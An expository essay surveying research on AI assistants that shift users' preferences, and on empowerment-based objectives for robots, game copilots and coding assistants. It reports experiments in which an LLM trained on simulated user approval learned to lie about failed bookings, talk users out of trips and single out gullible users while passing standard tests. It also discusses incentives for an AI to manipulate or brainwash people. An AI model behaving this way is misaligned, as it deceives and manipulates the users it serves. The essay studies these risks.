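Versions of a person who don't exist yet also have a veto. In the earlier kitchen example, the rule would let an assistant improve the cake if nothing else got worse. But if the money for a new oven came out of the soup budget, a soup-loving version of the diner would object, and her objection counts as long as the assistant could turn the cake lover into her. A person who is easier to manipulate has more possible selves, so the rule lets the assistant help her in fewer ways.

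### Short horizons and long ones

If the trouble comes from planning ahead, one fix might be to stop the assistant from doing so. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues gives this idea some support. It covers worlds with no randomness, in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after changing. If the assistant could earn a higher average reward per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one, then with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the person.

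Changing somebody lowers the assistant's score once but raises it at every later step. The cake lover got her favourite dish 30% of the time, and as a soup lover she would get it every time. Suppose that the kitchen can't be improved, and that the campaign to change her taste would be unpleasant enough to cancel out the satisfaction of 20 perfect dinners. Each dinner afterwards would gain an average of 0.7 of a perfect dinner, so the total gain would exceed the loss by the 29th.

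A short horizon removes this incentive but creates others. It rewards clickbait because the system's score doesn't include the effects of the reader's later distrust, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon could in turn reward the system for building addictive habits, which take time to form and to raise its score.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may pick one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

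### Bob and the personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can build assistants that help only where the benefit is unambiguous, which often means doing nothing, or they can make contestable judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable and sometimes get them wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without any general theory of whose preferences count.

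Their best argument for this conclusion is an example in which influence looks good. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being nudged. Once energized, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being nudged, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she's tired.

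These numbers are the same as Bob's, so each rule gives the same result for Diana as for Bob. Maximizing real-time or final reward gets Diana off the couch but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the rules that protect Bob leave Diana where she is. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the assistant to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these rewards and transitions can produce both outcomes.

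One could object that the numbers leave out what makes the two cases different and that a fuller description would include it. The paper partly accepts this, but replies that designers will rarely get all the relevant information out of people. That seems right, but it makes the result narrower than a general impossibility result. The example rules out formulas based only on how much each self likes each action, but not formulas that also take into account how the change came about, which is the kind of information Elster and Christman wanted before they would call a desire someone's own.

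Preferences about preferences would help too. Even on the couch, Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise, and the paper acknowledges that its reward functions can't express that wish directly. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with momentary wants at one level and goals, long-term commitments and abstract values at others. On that picture, the trainer sides with Diana's commitments against a passing want. But somebody still has to decide that commitments should take priority, and the same rule could favor a conspiracy theorist's commitment to the theory.

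### Language models trained on approval

How much this matters for existing systems depends on which rule their training resembles. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommender systems by reinforcement learning to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The standard method for training chatbots on human feedback has people compare finished responses. The paper likens this to final reward, because a response can sway its reader before she judges it, or to myopic reward if the whole response is treated as a single step. Both analogies rest on idealized assumptions.

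*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on what such training does when the feedback is easy to exploit. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model. Other language models played the users and rated its conversations. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

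Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drinking, theft or violence. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation assumed that they would enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers admit that this set-up was unrealistic.

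The booking experiment comes closest to Berlin's worry. Users asked the model to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to lie that it had made the booking. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but talked users out of the trip instead, which left them with no reason to complain about the failed booking.

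When the researchers made only 2% of users in the therapy setting gullible or overdependent, the model learned to recognize them and behave badly only with them. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm.

These results don't show lasting changes in what people want. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes to a person's preferences or values. The experiment had no real users, and its conversations lasted one or two turns. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce a significant increase in harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about the theorem's prediction for long horizons. Similar behaviour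 also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### What real users approve of

The more recent *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

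In the study, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Values here are lasting principles, not passing preferences. For instance, someone who cares about a forest might talk to an assistant about a plan to clear it and, under pressure she doesn't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should come first. Her value judgment would then be inauthentic, even though she has the facts right.

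A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they looked for users handing moral questions over to the assistant. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask the assistant whether she's a good person. In a severe case, she systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant and might say that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

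Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in fewer, but still in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. When value judgments were at risk, users had nearly always asked for the verdict and seldom argued with it.

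The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method depends on the user recognizing the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose values have shifted without her noticing is very unlikely to do that.

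Sharma and colleagues also examined how users felt about such exchanges, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions, got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions, but low ratings are to be expected there because those signs often include expressions of regret.

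This fits the worry about satisfaction scores, but it doesn't prove that users liked the distortion itself. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Companies often train a preference model to predict which response people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. They don't usually train directly on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. To test a preference model, the researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which the assistant might take over the user's judgment, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then had the preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger sets, which imitates training increasingly hard on its scores.

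The share of disempowering replies changed little. So this preference model didn't encourage such replies, as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them either, even on prompts chosen to elicit them.

These results don't test an empowerment objective, which would reward a model for increasing the user's control. Williams and colleagues trained their models on simulated approval, and Anthropic trained its preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The results show which behaviour satisfaction-based scores reward, but a system trained to increase people's control might behave better or worse.

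Sharma and colleagues suggest training preference models with empowerment as an explicit part of the training signal. They consider a person empowered if she understands her situation and acts from her own values, so even a prisoner with very few options can be empowered. This differs from channel capacity and other counts of what a person could bring about. But it makes the score depend on her values again. An assistant could make her actions fit her values by changing either the actions or the values, and only the requirement of authenticity rules out changing the values.

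That requirement would be hard to enforce in training. In the preference-model test, the grading model sometimes graded two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on those grades might learn to add the phrase and still decide for the user.

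## Assistants scored by how much a person's actions determine what happens

An assistant trained on a person's approval can score well by changing that person. Empowerment objectives instead score the assistant by what the person's own actions can bring about. Researchers applied this idea to simulated robots in 2017 and to a coding assistant that they tested with programmers in 2025. The early objectives measure what a person could do, while later ones measure what she actually does. The later measure is easier to compute but gives the assistant an incentive to disrupt her habits.

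### Robots that keep a person's options open

In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. Real robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, tried to get similar behaviour from three versions of channel capacity, the most information that actions could carry about what happens later.

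Human empowerment measures how much a person's actions determine what she later perceives. A robot that maximizes it keeps her able to act, which serves much of the purpose of the law against harm. Transfer empowerment measures how much her actions determine what the robot perceives. It is high when the robot stays where she can affect it and reacts to her consistently, which is a rough form of obedience. Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions determine what its own sensors detect. A broken robot has no empowerment, so maximizing it looks like self-preservation.

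In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. The robot calculates how much empowerment she would have for each place it could stand, and the best places are those where its body blocks the beam. This happens only when she is close enough to get past the beam within the few steps that the robot looks ahead. Places right beside her score badly because the robot would be in her way. The robot needs only a model of how she can move and what she can sense, without being told that lasers are bad or that she wants to cross the room.

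The score does not depend on whether she wants to cross, since the calculation is, as Salge and Polani put it, "not bound to a particular behavior strategy". If the robot persuaded her that there was nothing worth seeing on the other side, her empowerment would stay the same. The objective therefore gives the robot no direct incentive to change her goals.

Salge and Polani also considered measuring transfer empowerment in the other direction, from the robot's actions to what the person perceives. An earlier experiment had used this measure to keep a computer-controlled companion close to the player in a dungeon game. Measured this way, some of the robot's influence passes through the person's own reactions. Salge and Polani advise against this direction, partly because it could give the robot an incentive to take control away from the person. They also say the robot can't optimize the part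 of the path that runs through the human. That assumption is fair for a machine that blocks lasers but poor for an assistant that talks to people all day, because such an assistant could raise its score by making them easier to steer.

The designer's choices still favour some goals over others. If the robot's model of a person records only her position, the score measures her freedom to move and leaves out everything else she might care about. The time horizon also matters, which Salge and Polani illustrate with environmental law. Such law restricts what people may do now to prevent damage later, so a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would count the restriction as a loss without counting the benefit.

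### The lander that wouldn't land

Du and colleagues, whose block-moving assistant appeared earlier, went on to test the idea with real people. They trained their assistants by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

where R_original covers everything that has nothing to do with the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the assistant's estimate of her empowerment, and c_emp sets how heavily that estimate counts.

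Exact empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is waiting to play, so the program uses a rough substitute. It simulates ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measures the variance of their end points. In the gridworld, when the person started in the centre, reaching the goal took 6.7 steps on average with this substitute, compared with 4.8 with a direct count of reachable states. When the person started in a corner, the substitute failed in one of 100 trials.

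The test with people used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the pilot steers a spacecraft with one main and two side thrusters and tries to land it between two flags. The flags appear in a different place each time, and most people find the game very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot, a program that receives the pilot's commands and can replace them. The copilot earned reward for landing between the flags but wasn't given their location, which it could infer only from the pilot's last 20 commands.

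The first tests paired the copilots with simulated pilots, each with a different impairment. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 8.5% of games with an ordinary copilot and in 30.7% with a copilot whose reward included the empowerment term. For a pilot that kept repeating its last action, the term made almost no difference (37.3% with it and 38.4% without it).

Twenty people then played 50 games with each kind of copilot, without knowing how the two differed, while the copilots continued to learn. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. Although the objective is named for empowerment, the evidence that players felt more in control is weaker. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with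 the empowering copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the empowering copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their control over the side thrusters.

These results depend on a very small weight. Du and colleagues tried values of c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. This is expected under the scoring rule, because a craft in steady flight can reach many different places in the next few seconds. A craft that has landed stays where it is, so landing loses most of the score.

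The copilot frustrated the pilot's goal of landing but had no means of changing it. An assistant that can talk could also keep the craft in the air by talking the pilot out of wanting to land, and then it wouldn't need to override her. The pressure to change her goal is indirect, because the goal affects the score by determining whether she heads for states that score badly. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give a more serious example among the risks of their method. Having a child leaves a family with far fewer holiday destinations to choose from, but an assistant shouldn't stop people from having children for that reason.

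### Measuring what a person does

Channel capacity is hard to compute in complicated settings because it requires a search over every way the person might behave. Myers and colleagues dropped the search. Their objective, effective empowerment, uses only the behaviour that the assistant observes:

E = expected value of the sum over t of γᵗ × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the person's action, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ makes distant states less likely to be sampled and gives later terms in the sum less weight. I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) is mutual information as before, but for an observer who already knows the present state. Because the formula has no "max", the score depends on the person's actual habits.

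To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to recognize which later states tend to follow from the current one. One network is given the person's action and the other isn't, and the assistant's reward is the difference between their scores. The reward is high when including the action makes the later state much easier to recognize, which means the action mattered. On average, the difference equals the mutual information, apart from a constant that doesn't affect what the assistant learns.

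In the block-moving task, the new method matched Du and colleagues' method with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*, with a simulated cook trained to imitate demonstrations. In a cramped kitchen, the team earned an average reward of 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method.

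In another kitchen, one pot was nearly full, and filling it would have been the quickest way to finish a dish. The assistant instead waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. The score rewards this because following the cook's lead gives the cook's action more influence over what happens.

### Why a settled habit scores badly

Suppose a woman gets a drink from a machine every morning. She picks tea 95% of the time and coffee the rest, and the machine always pours what she picks. Seeing the cup then tells an observer exactly what she picked, so the information equals the uncertainty about her choice beforehand:

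−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

Someone who wavers evenly between the two drinks gets 1 bit from the same machine. Both people get what they pick every time.

The assistant can raise the tea drinker's score by improving the machine or by making her taste less settled. The table shows how much each change adds to her score if the machine starts out pouring the wrong drink one time in five.

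| | Machine right 80% of the time | Machine always right |
|---|---|---|
| She picks tea 95% of the time | 0.06 bits | 0.29 bits |
| She picks tea half the time | 0.28 bits | 1.00 bits |

While the machine is faulty, repairing it adds 0.23 bits and unsettling her adds 0.22. Once the machine works, unsettling her adds 0.71 bits. The assistant's incentive to change her therefore grows as the machine improves, and is strongest when the assistant has no more useful work to do.

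Channel capacity equals the value in the bottom row, whoever is using the machine. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in general that the information in a person's actual behaviour can't exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over a set of possible behaviours that includes the actual one. An assistant that changes only the person's behaviour can therefore gain at most the difference between the two measures, which can be nearly the whole capacity for someone with firm habits.

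New options add little to such a person's effective empowerment. Suppose the assistant adds juice to the machine, and she now picks tea 95% of the time and coffee and juice 2.5% each. Capacity rises from 1 bit to 1.58, but her effective empowerment rises by only 0.05 bits. Getting her to pick the original two drinks equally often would raise it by about 14 times as much.

A person's score rises when an observer can't predict her behaviour from the situation, so varied wants alone don't raise it. The formula measures only information beyond what the present state already reveals. Someone who drinks tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends has varied wants, but if the state includes the day of the week, she scores zero, because anyone who knows the day can predict her drink. For their proofs, Myers and colleagues use a version that takes her whole history into account, so strict alternation between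 tea and coffee would also score zero.

The reason she is unpredictable doesn't affect her score either. A woman who wakes up with a strong and different craving each morning gets the same score as one who doesn't care and flips a coin. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a measure that does separate them, called goal revelation. It measures how much the outcome reveals about what the person was trying to get, and it is zero for someone whose actions don't depend on her goal. But they show that rewiring an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome leaves goal revelation unchanged. Effective empowerment doesn't change in this example either, as long as she makes the same choices. If the tea button always poured coffee and the coffee button always poured tea, she would still score 0.29 bits.

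The definition also affects the size of the incentive. The figures of 0.29 and 1 bit apply if the later state is the very next one, or if the choice leaves a lasting trace. Suppose instead that she chooses afresh each morning, yesterday's cup leaves no trace, and γ is 0.9. Nine times in ten, the sampled state is a later morning, which today's cup does not help predict. Each choice is then worth about 0.005 bits for the tea drinker and 0.007 for the waverer. The waverer still scores higher, but the score is less than 1.5 times the tea drinker's, instead of about 3.5 times.

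Informal explanations of effective empowerment tend to obscure its dependence on habits. Myers and colleagues describe it as the size of the set of futures a person can reach, and they equate it with the distance between the person's average future and the most distant one within reach. For the tea drinker, that distance is large, about 4.3 bits, because she rarely picks coffee. But mutual information is an average that weights each distance by how often she takes the action that leads to it, so the distance for coffee counts for little. The largest distance and the mutual information would match if she chose tea and coffee in the proportions that achieve channel capacity, but she doesn't.

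A later paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), makes the same slip. It compares two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and says the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it doesn't choose to leave. But under the paper's own formula, the key adds no effective empowerment if the agent never uses it.

### What the link to reward guarantees

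Myers and colleagues prove that a high score is good news for people on average. They assume that the person is approximately rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value to her), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. They draw her reward function from a distribution of possible ones and call her average reward over that distribution J, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is close enough to 1, then

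√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.72. With β = 5, for example, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27.

The inequality guarantees a minimum average reward that rises with the score, but a person with a low score can still have a high average reward. The tea drinker with a working machine gets what she wants every morning and still scores far below the waverer. An assistant that made her preferences less settled would raise the guaranteed minimum without making her better off, and might well leave her worse off.

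The proof also assumes that the person could reach any state given enough time, and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the ways of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states of the world. Myers and colleagues suggest that this distribution could represent uncertainty about one person's goal, a range of skills she might try out, or a population of people who want different things. In each case, the goals are already extremely varied. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can be adapted to other distributions if they add a correction for states that people are more likely to want.

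The first step of the proof shows why variety matters. Over a very long horizon, the effects of an action fade, and the action reveals only which goal the person will keep pursuing. The proof therefore bounds effective empowerment by the information that the person's actions carry about her reward function. If she has one settled goal that was never in doubt, her actions carry no such information, so the bound is zero and the theorem implies nothing about how well she is doing.

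The proof also assumes that the distribution of goals stays fixed while the assistant acts. That is reasonable for an assistant that moves blocks or onions. If the assistant can influence what people want, the distribution depends on its behaviour, and the theorem no longer shows that a higher score is good for them. This problem remains even if the objective is meant only for a varied population, in which one person's settled habits average out, because the assistant is still scored on the particular person it is helping and can gain by changing what she wants.

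### A coding assistant that stops when there is a decision to make

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the objective to coding assistants built on language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Such assistants often write a long block of code that is mostly right but includes a wrong guess about what the programmer intended, which she then has to find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and then stop.

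Their method, called Empower, starts from finished programs. It cuts each program off at a random point and asks a language model how likely the next piece of text is, given what comes before. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ (probability of the whole continuation) < η

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. A threshold of 0.32 requires the model to give the whole continuation a probability of at least 80%, and a threshold of 4 requires only about 6%. Predictable text passes easily. When the programmer reaches a real choice, the probability drops and the training example ends there.

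The predictability of text is only fairly loosely connected to its effective empowerment. The information that a programmer's next token (a word or part of a word) carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. Predictable text therefore has low effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little control by letting the assistant write it. Unpredictable text can also have low effective empowerment. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, so some of the decisions the assistant leaves to the programmer will be trivial.

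The training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution attempted by Gemma-3-27B-it, a language model from Google. The same model simulated the programmer in tests on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens of its own. With an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. The advantage varied a lot between models. When a larger Llama model simulated the programmer and the assistant was based on Qwen3-8B, it solved 21.8%, compared with 19.8% for the best alternative, a difference within the margin of error.

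Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the Empower assistant with a threshold of 4, and the other was the same Llama model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers picked this pair after a pilot study in which people tended to prefer them to other versions.

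| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Share who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted later per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance wasn't. According to the plain-language summary of the version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, this means that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work. That may be right, but the Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long. People may simply prefer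 an assistant that interrupts less, and the study didn't include one that was equally brief for some other reason. The simulated tests did include assistants trained to write short continuations of a fixed length, and Empower solved more problems than they did.

This work is based on effective empowerment, which in principle gives a higher score when a programmer's next move is hard to guess. The training method mostly avoids this problem. The assistant learns from existing programs and is never rewarded for what a programmer does next, so it can't learn that confusing her would raise the score. Predictable programmers even get more help, because the assistant writes more when the next lines are obvious.

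This protection comes from the training method and would disappear if developers went back to the reinforcement learning that Myers and colleagues used. A coding assistant rewarded for effective empowerment over months of work with the same programmer would score higher if she became less consistent. Ellis and colleagues propose extending their approach to assistants that act for people whenever the next action is predictable. Such an assistant would have the same protection as long as it learned only from records of past behaviour.

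### Whether anyone's goals could have changed

None of these experiments included a person whose goals the assistant could change to score higher. Salge and Polani's simulated people had a range of possible movements but no goals. In the block-moving task and the cooking game, the environment fixed the simulated person's goal. Myers and colleagues also mention letting the simulated human keep learning alongside the assistant, which could make the human's behaviour more or less predictable but would not change the human's task.

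The *Lunar Lander* and coding studies involved real people, whose wants could change, but neither study measured whether they did. The game or the researchers set the participants' goals, and participants spent at most 50 games or 15 minutes with each assistant. The lander's copilot learned while people played, but its empowerment term came from random simulated flights, so the players' wants couldn't affect that term directly. The coding assistant had finished training before the participants used it.

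Yang and colleagues trained assistants by reinforcement learning on a user's effective empowerment, in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. The bystander ended up with less control than under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The training objective did not include the bystander, whose loss was a side effect of helping the user. Maximizing one person's effective empowerment can therefore do harm that the score doesn't measure. But Yang and colleagues kept the behaviour rules of the user and the bystander fixed to isolate the effect of the assistant's learning, and they note that real people might adapt.

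The pressure toward less predictable wants therefore follows from the formula, but nobody could have observed it in these experiments. A suitable test wouldn't be hard to build. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the cooking game, the cook comes to enjoy whatever he spends his time doing. Researchers could train the assistant on his effective empowerment and check whether a cook who starts with a strong preference for handling plates ends up divided between plates and onions, even though the kitchen works no better than before.

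## The 2022 dispute over whether an empowering AI would make people want only power

None of the assistants tested so far could raise its score by changing what somebody wanted. An AI much more capable than people probably could. In 2022, users of LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post, argued about whether it would. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) started the argument. Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed that a powerful AI only needs to give people power, because power helps with almost everything else, so designers don't need to teach it what people value.

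### Why power might stand in for almost any goal

The proposal relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to sail round the world will both do better if they are alive, healthy, rich and well connected. Cannell argued that the further away a goal is, the more the best plans for reaching it resemble the best plans for reaching any other. An AI that increases a person's power today would then be doing almost what it would do if it knew her long-term goals. In the comments he went further and called the two identical.

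Cannell also made a safety argument. A selfish AI would need some way to estimate its own power, and it would also need models of other people. An altruistic AI could use the same methods to maximize other people's power instead. Cannell concluded that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers people also applies to an AI that empowers itself. This is a fair answer to the objection that power is too hard to compute. It is less help with objections about what happens to the person, since a selfish AI has no principal whose wants it might change.

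"Identical" is also too strong. Cannell's argument resembles theorems by Turner and colleagues, which cover tendencies across many possible goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) point out in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* that the theorems don't guarantee that an agent with a given goal will keep its options open.

A more serious gap is that the argument holds the person's goals fixed. A woman who wants to found a school has reason to want money. She also has reason to keep wanting the school, since she will never found it if she loses interest, however rich she becomes. Keeping almost any goal is therefore a means to achieving it, just as money is. Channel capacity, the measure Cannell had in mind, includes the money but not whether she keeps her goal.

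### A helper that blocked the way

Cannell cited Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments as an early test of his idea. They trained an assistant to increase the choices of another agent, which they called the leader, without telling the assistant what the leader wanted. They measured choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states that the leader has some chance of being in after n steps.
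- **Entropic choice** is the uncertainty about which state that will be, given what the assistant does in the meantime.
- **Immediate choice** looks only one step ahead. If each action leads to a different state, it equals the uncertainty about the leader's next action.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compute all three measures from the leader's actual behaviour, so the results are closer to effective empowerment than to channel capacity. As with the tea drinker, settled behaviour lowers the leader's immediate choice, and often her entropic choice too. Discrete choice is much less sensitive to her goals. The researchers assume that she favours better actions but never completely rules out worse ones, so discrete choice counts every state she can reach, whether or not she wants to go there.

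In one gridworld, a door separated the leader from an apple and stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. Assistants that took enough of the future into account stood on it. In another gridworld, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the leader needed no help. Some assistants kept out of the way. But assistants that looked only a step or so ahead when measuring choice, while still giving later scores a lot of weight, stood in the entrance and kept the leader from the apple. Their score fell whenever the leader entered the corridor, because a dead end offers few options.

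The researchers also tried Du and colleagues' older method with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only with horizons of 1 or 2, so only a horizon of 2 passed both tests.

The approach did well in other games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and an assistant trained on the leader's immediate choice helped about as much as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained on immediate choice protected the leader better than those trained on her reward, perhaps because they got feedback at every step instead of only when something went wrong. In a third task, an assistant divided goods between two consumers whose tastes it didn't know. The consumers' attempts to consume what they wanted failed about 8% of the time, the same as with an assistant trained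 on their preferences. When the assistant divided goods at random, 34% of attempts failed.

The blocked corridor is the most relevant result here, because the leader wanted something that would reduce her options. The assistant could only get in her way, since the researchers had frozen what she had learned before training it. They got the same results when they repeated the gridworld tests with both agents learning together from scratch. But the apple was still the leader's only reward, so what she wanted stayed the same even if she learned new behaviour.

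### Spending power, and wanting to spend it

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's post, imagined an assistant with more ways of achieving its goal. An AI trying to maximize his power would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. Ideally, it would persuade or rewrite him to want power as an end in itself, because then he would have no reason to give any up.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, agreed, and asked how the formula would distinguish two cases. In one, the AI spends Monday acquiring resources and gives them to somebody on Tuesday, to use for the rest of her life. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday on she is better at acquiring resources herself. The first is good and the second is bad, but she ends up with more power either way.

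The answer depends on when the AI measures her power. On Tuesday morning, money has raised her channel capacity, but brainwashing has not, because on Monday she could already have chosen to pursue power. An AI scored only on Tuesday's capacity would get Byrnes's two cases right. An AI also scored on her capacity in each later year would have an indirect incentive to change her goals, because the brainwashed, power-hungry woman will have more money by then.

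Cannell had anticipated part of the objection. In his post, he asked whether an AI that maximized his empowerment would try to change his values and make him less interested in things like sex, video games and fun, and answered "Yes and no". He thought influencing people with clever words would be an easy gain for the AI, and that it would eventually want to alter people's minds more directly, once their minds had become the main limit on their power. He expected such changes to be in people's long-term interest. He also found it plausible that the AI would want people to upload their minds to computers and have fewer biological children.

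In the comments, Cannell conceded that an AI focused on the long term would favour saving over spending, but thought the danger was small. He argued that an AI more capable than any human could create wealth for people much more effectively than it could brainwash them into creating it. He did see a steady pressure toward lower discount rates, meaning that people would come to care more about the future relative to the present. Designers could also have the AI learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why the title includes the word "almost".

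Byrnes and Cannell also disagreed about how much people would lose. Cannell wrote that the values furthest from power are the ones most likely to drift anyway as humans change, so building a mistaken version of them into an AI could be disastrous. Byrnes replied that these are the values that determine whether the distant future is worth having. He accepted that they might drift, but wanted them to develop into something people today would recognize as a continuation of human values.

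### A saver and a spender

A simple numerical example can test Cannell's reply about creating wealth. Suppose a woman can currently bring about 1,024 outcomes, a channel capacity of 10 bits, and that this number is proportional to her wealth. She is a spender whose wealth shrinks by 5% a year. The AI could turn her into a saver whose wealth grows by 5% a year, and it could also double her wealth at the start. The table shows her channel capacity after 20 years.

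| | AI leaves her wealth alone | AI doubles her wealth at the start |
|---|---|---|
| She remains a spender | 8.5 bits | 9.5 bits |
| She becomes a saver | 11.4 bits | 12.4 bits |

The AI adds 1 bit by doubling her wealth and 20 × log₂(1.05/0.95) = 2.9 bits by making her a saver. Neither gain depends on the other, and the two add up, because bits are logarithms and multiplying her wealth by a given factor always adds the same number of bits.

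The AI would have to multiply her wealth by 7.4 to gain as much as it does from changing her habits. A very capable AI might do far better, but even if it made her a thousand times richer, which would add 10 bits, it could still gain another 2.9 bits by making her thrifty. Cannell's reply would work if the AI had to choose between the two, for example because persuading her took up time that it could better use to make money. His remark about clever words suggests that persuasion would take little time.

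The reply is stronger if the AI gives her the money later. Suppose it gives her ten times her original wealth in year 20. She ends up with 10.4 times what she started with as a spender and 12.7 times as a saver, a difference of only 0.3 bits, because the gift is much larger than her savings. But if the AI also counts the years after the gift, it again has a reason to change her, because she now has a bigger fortune to spend.

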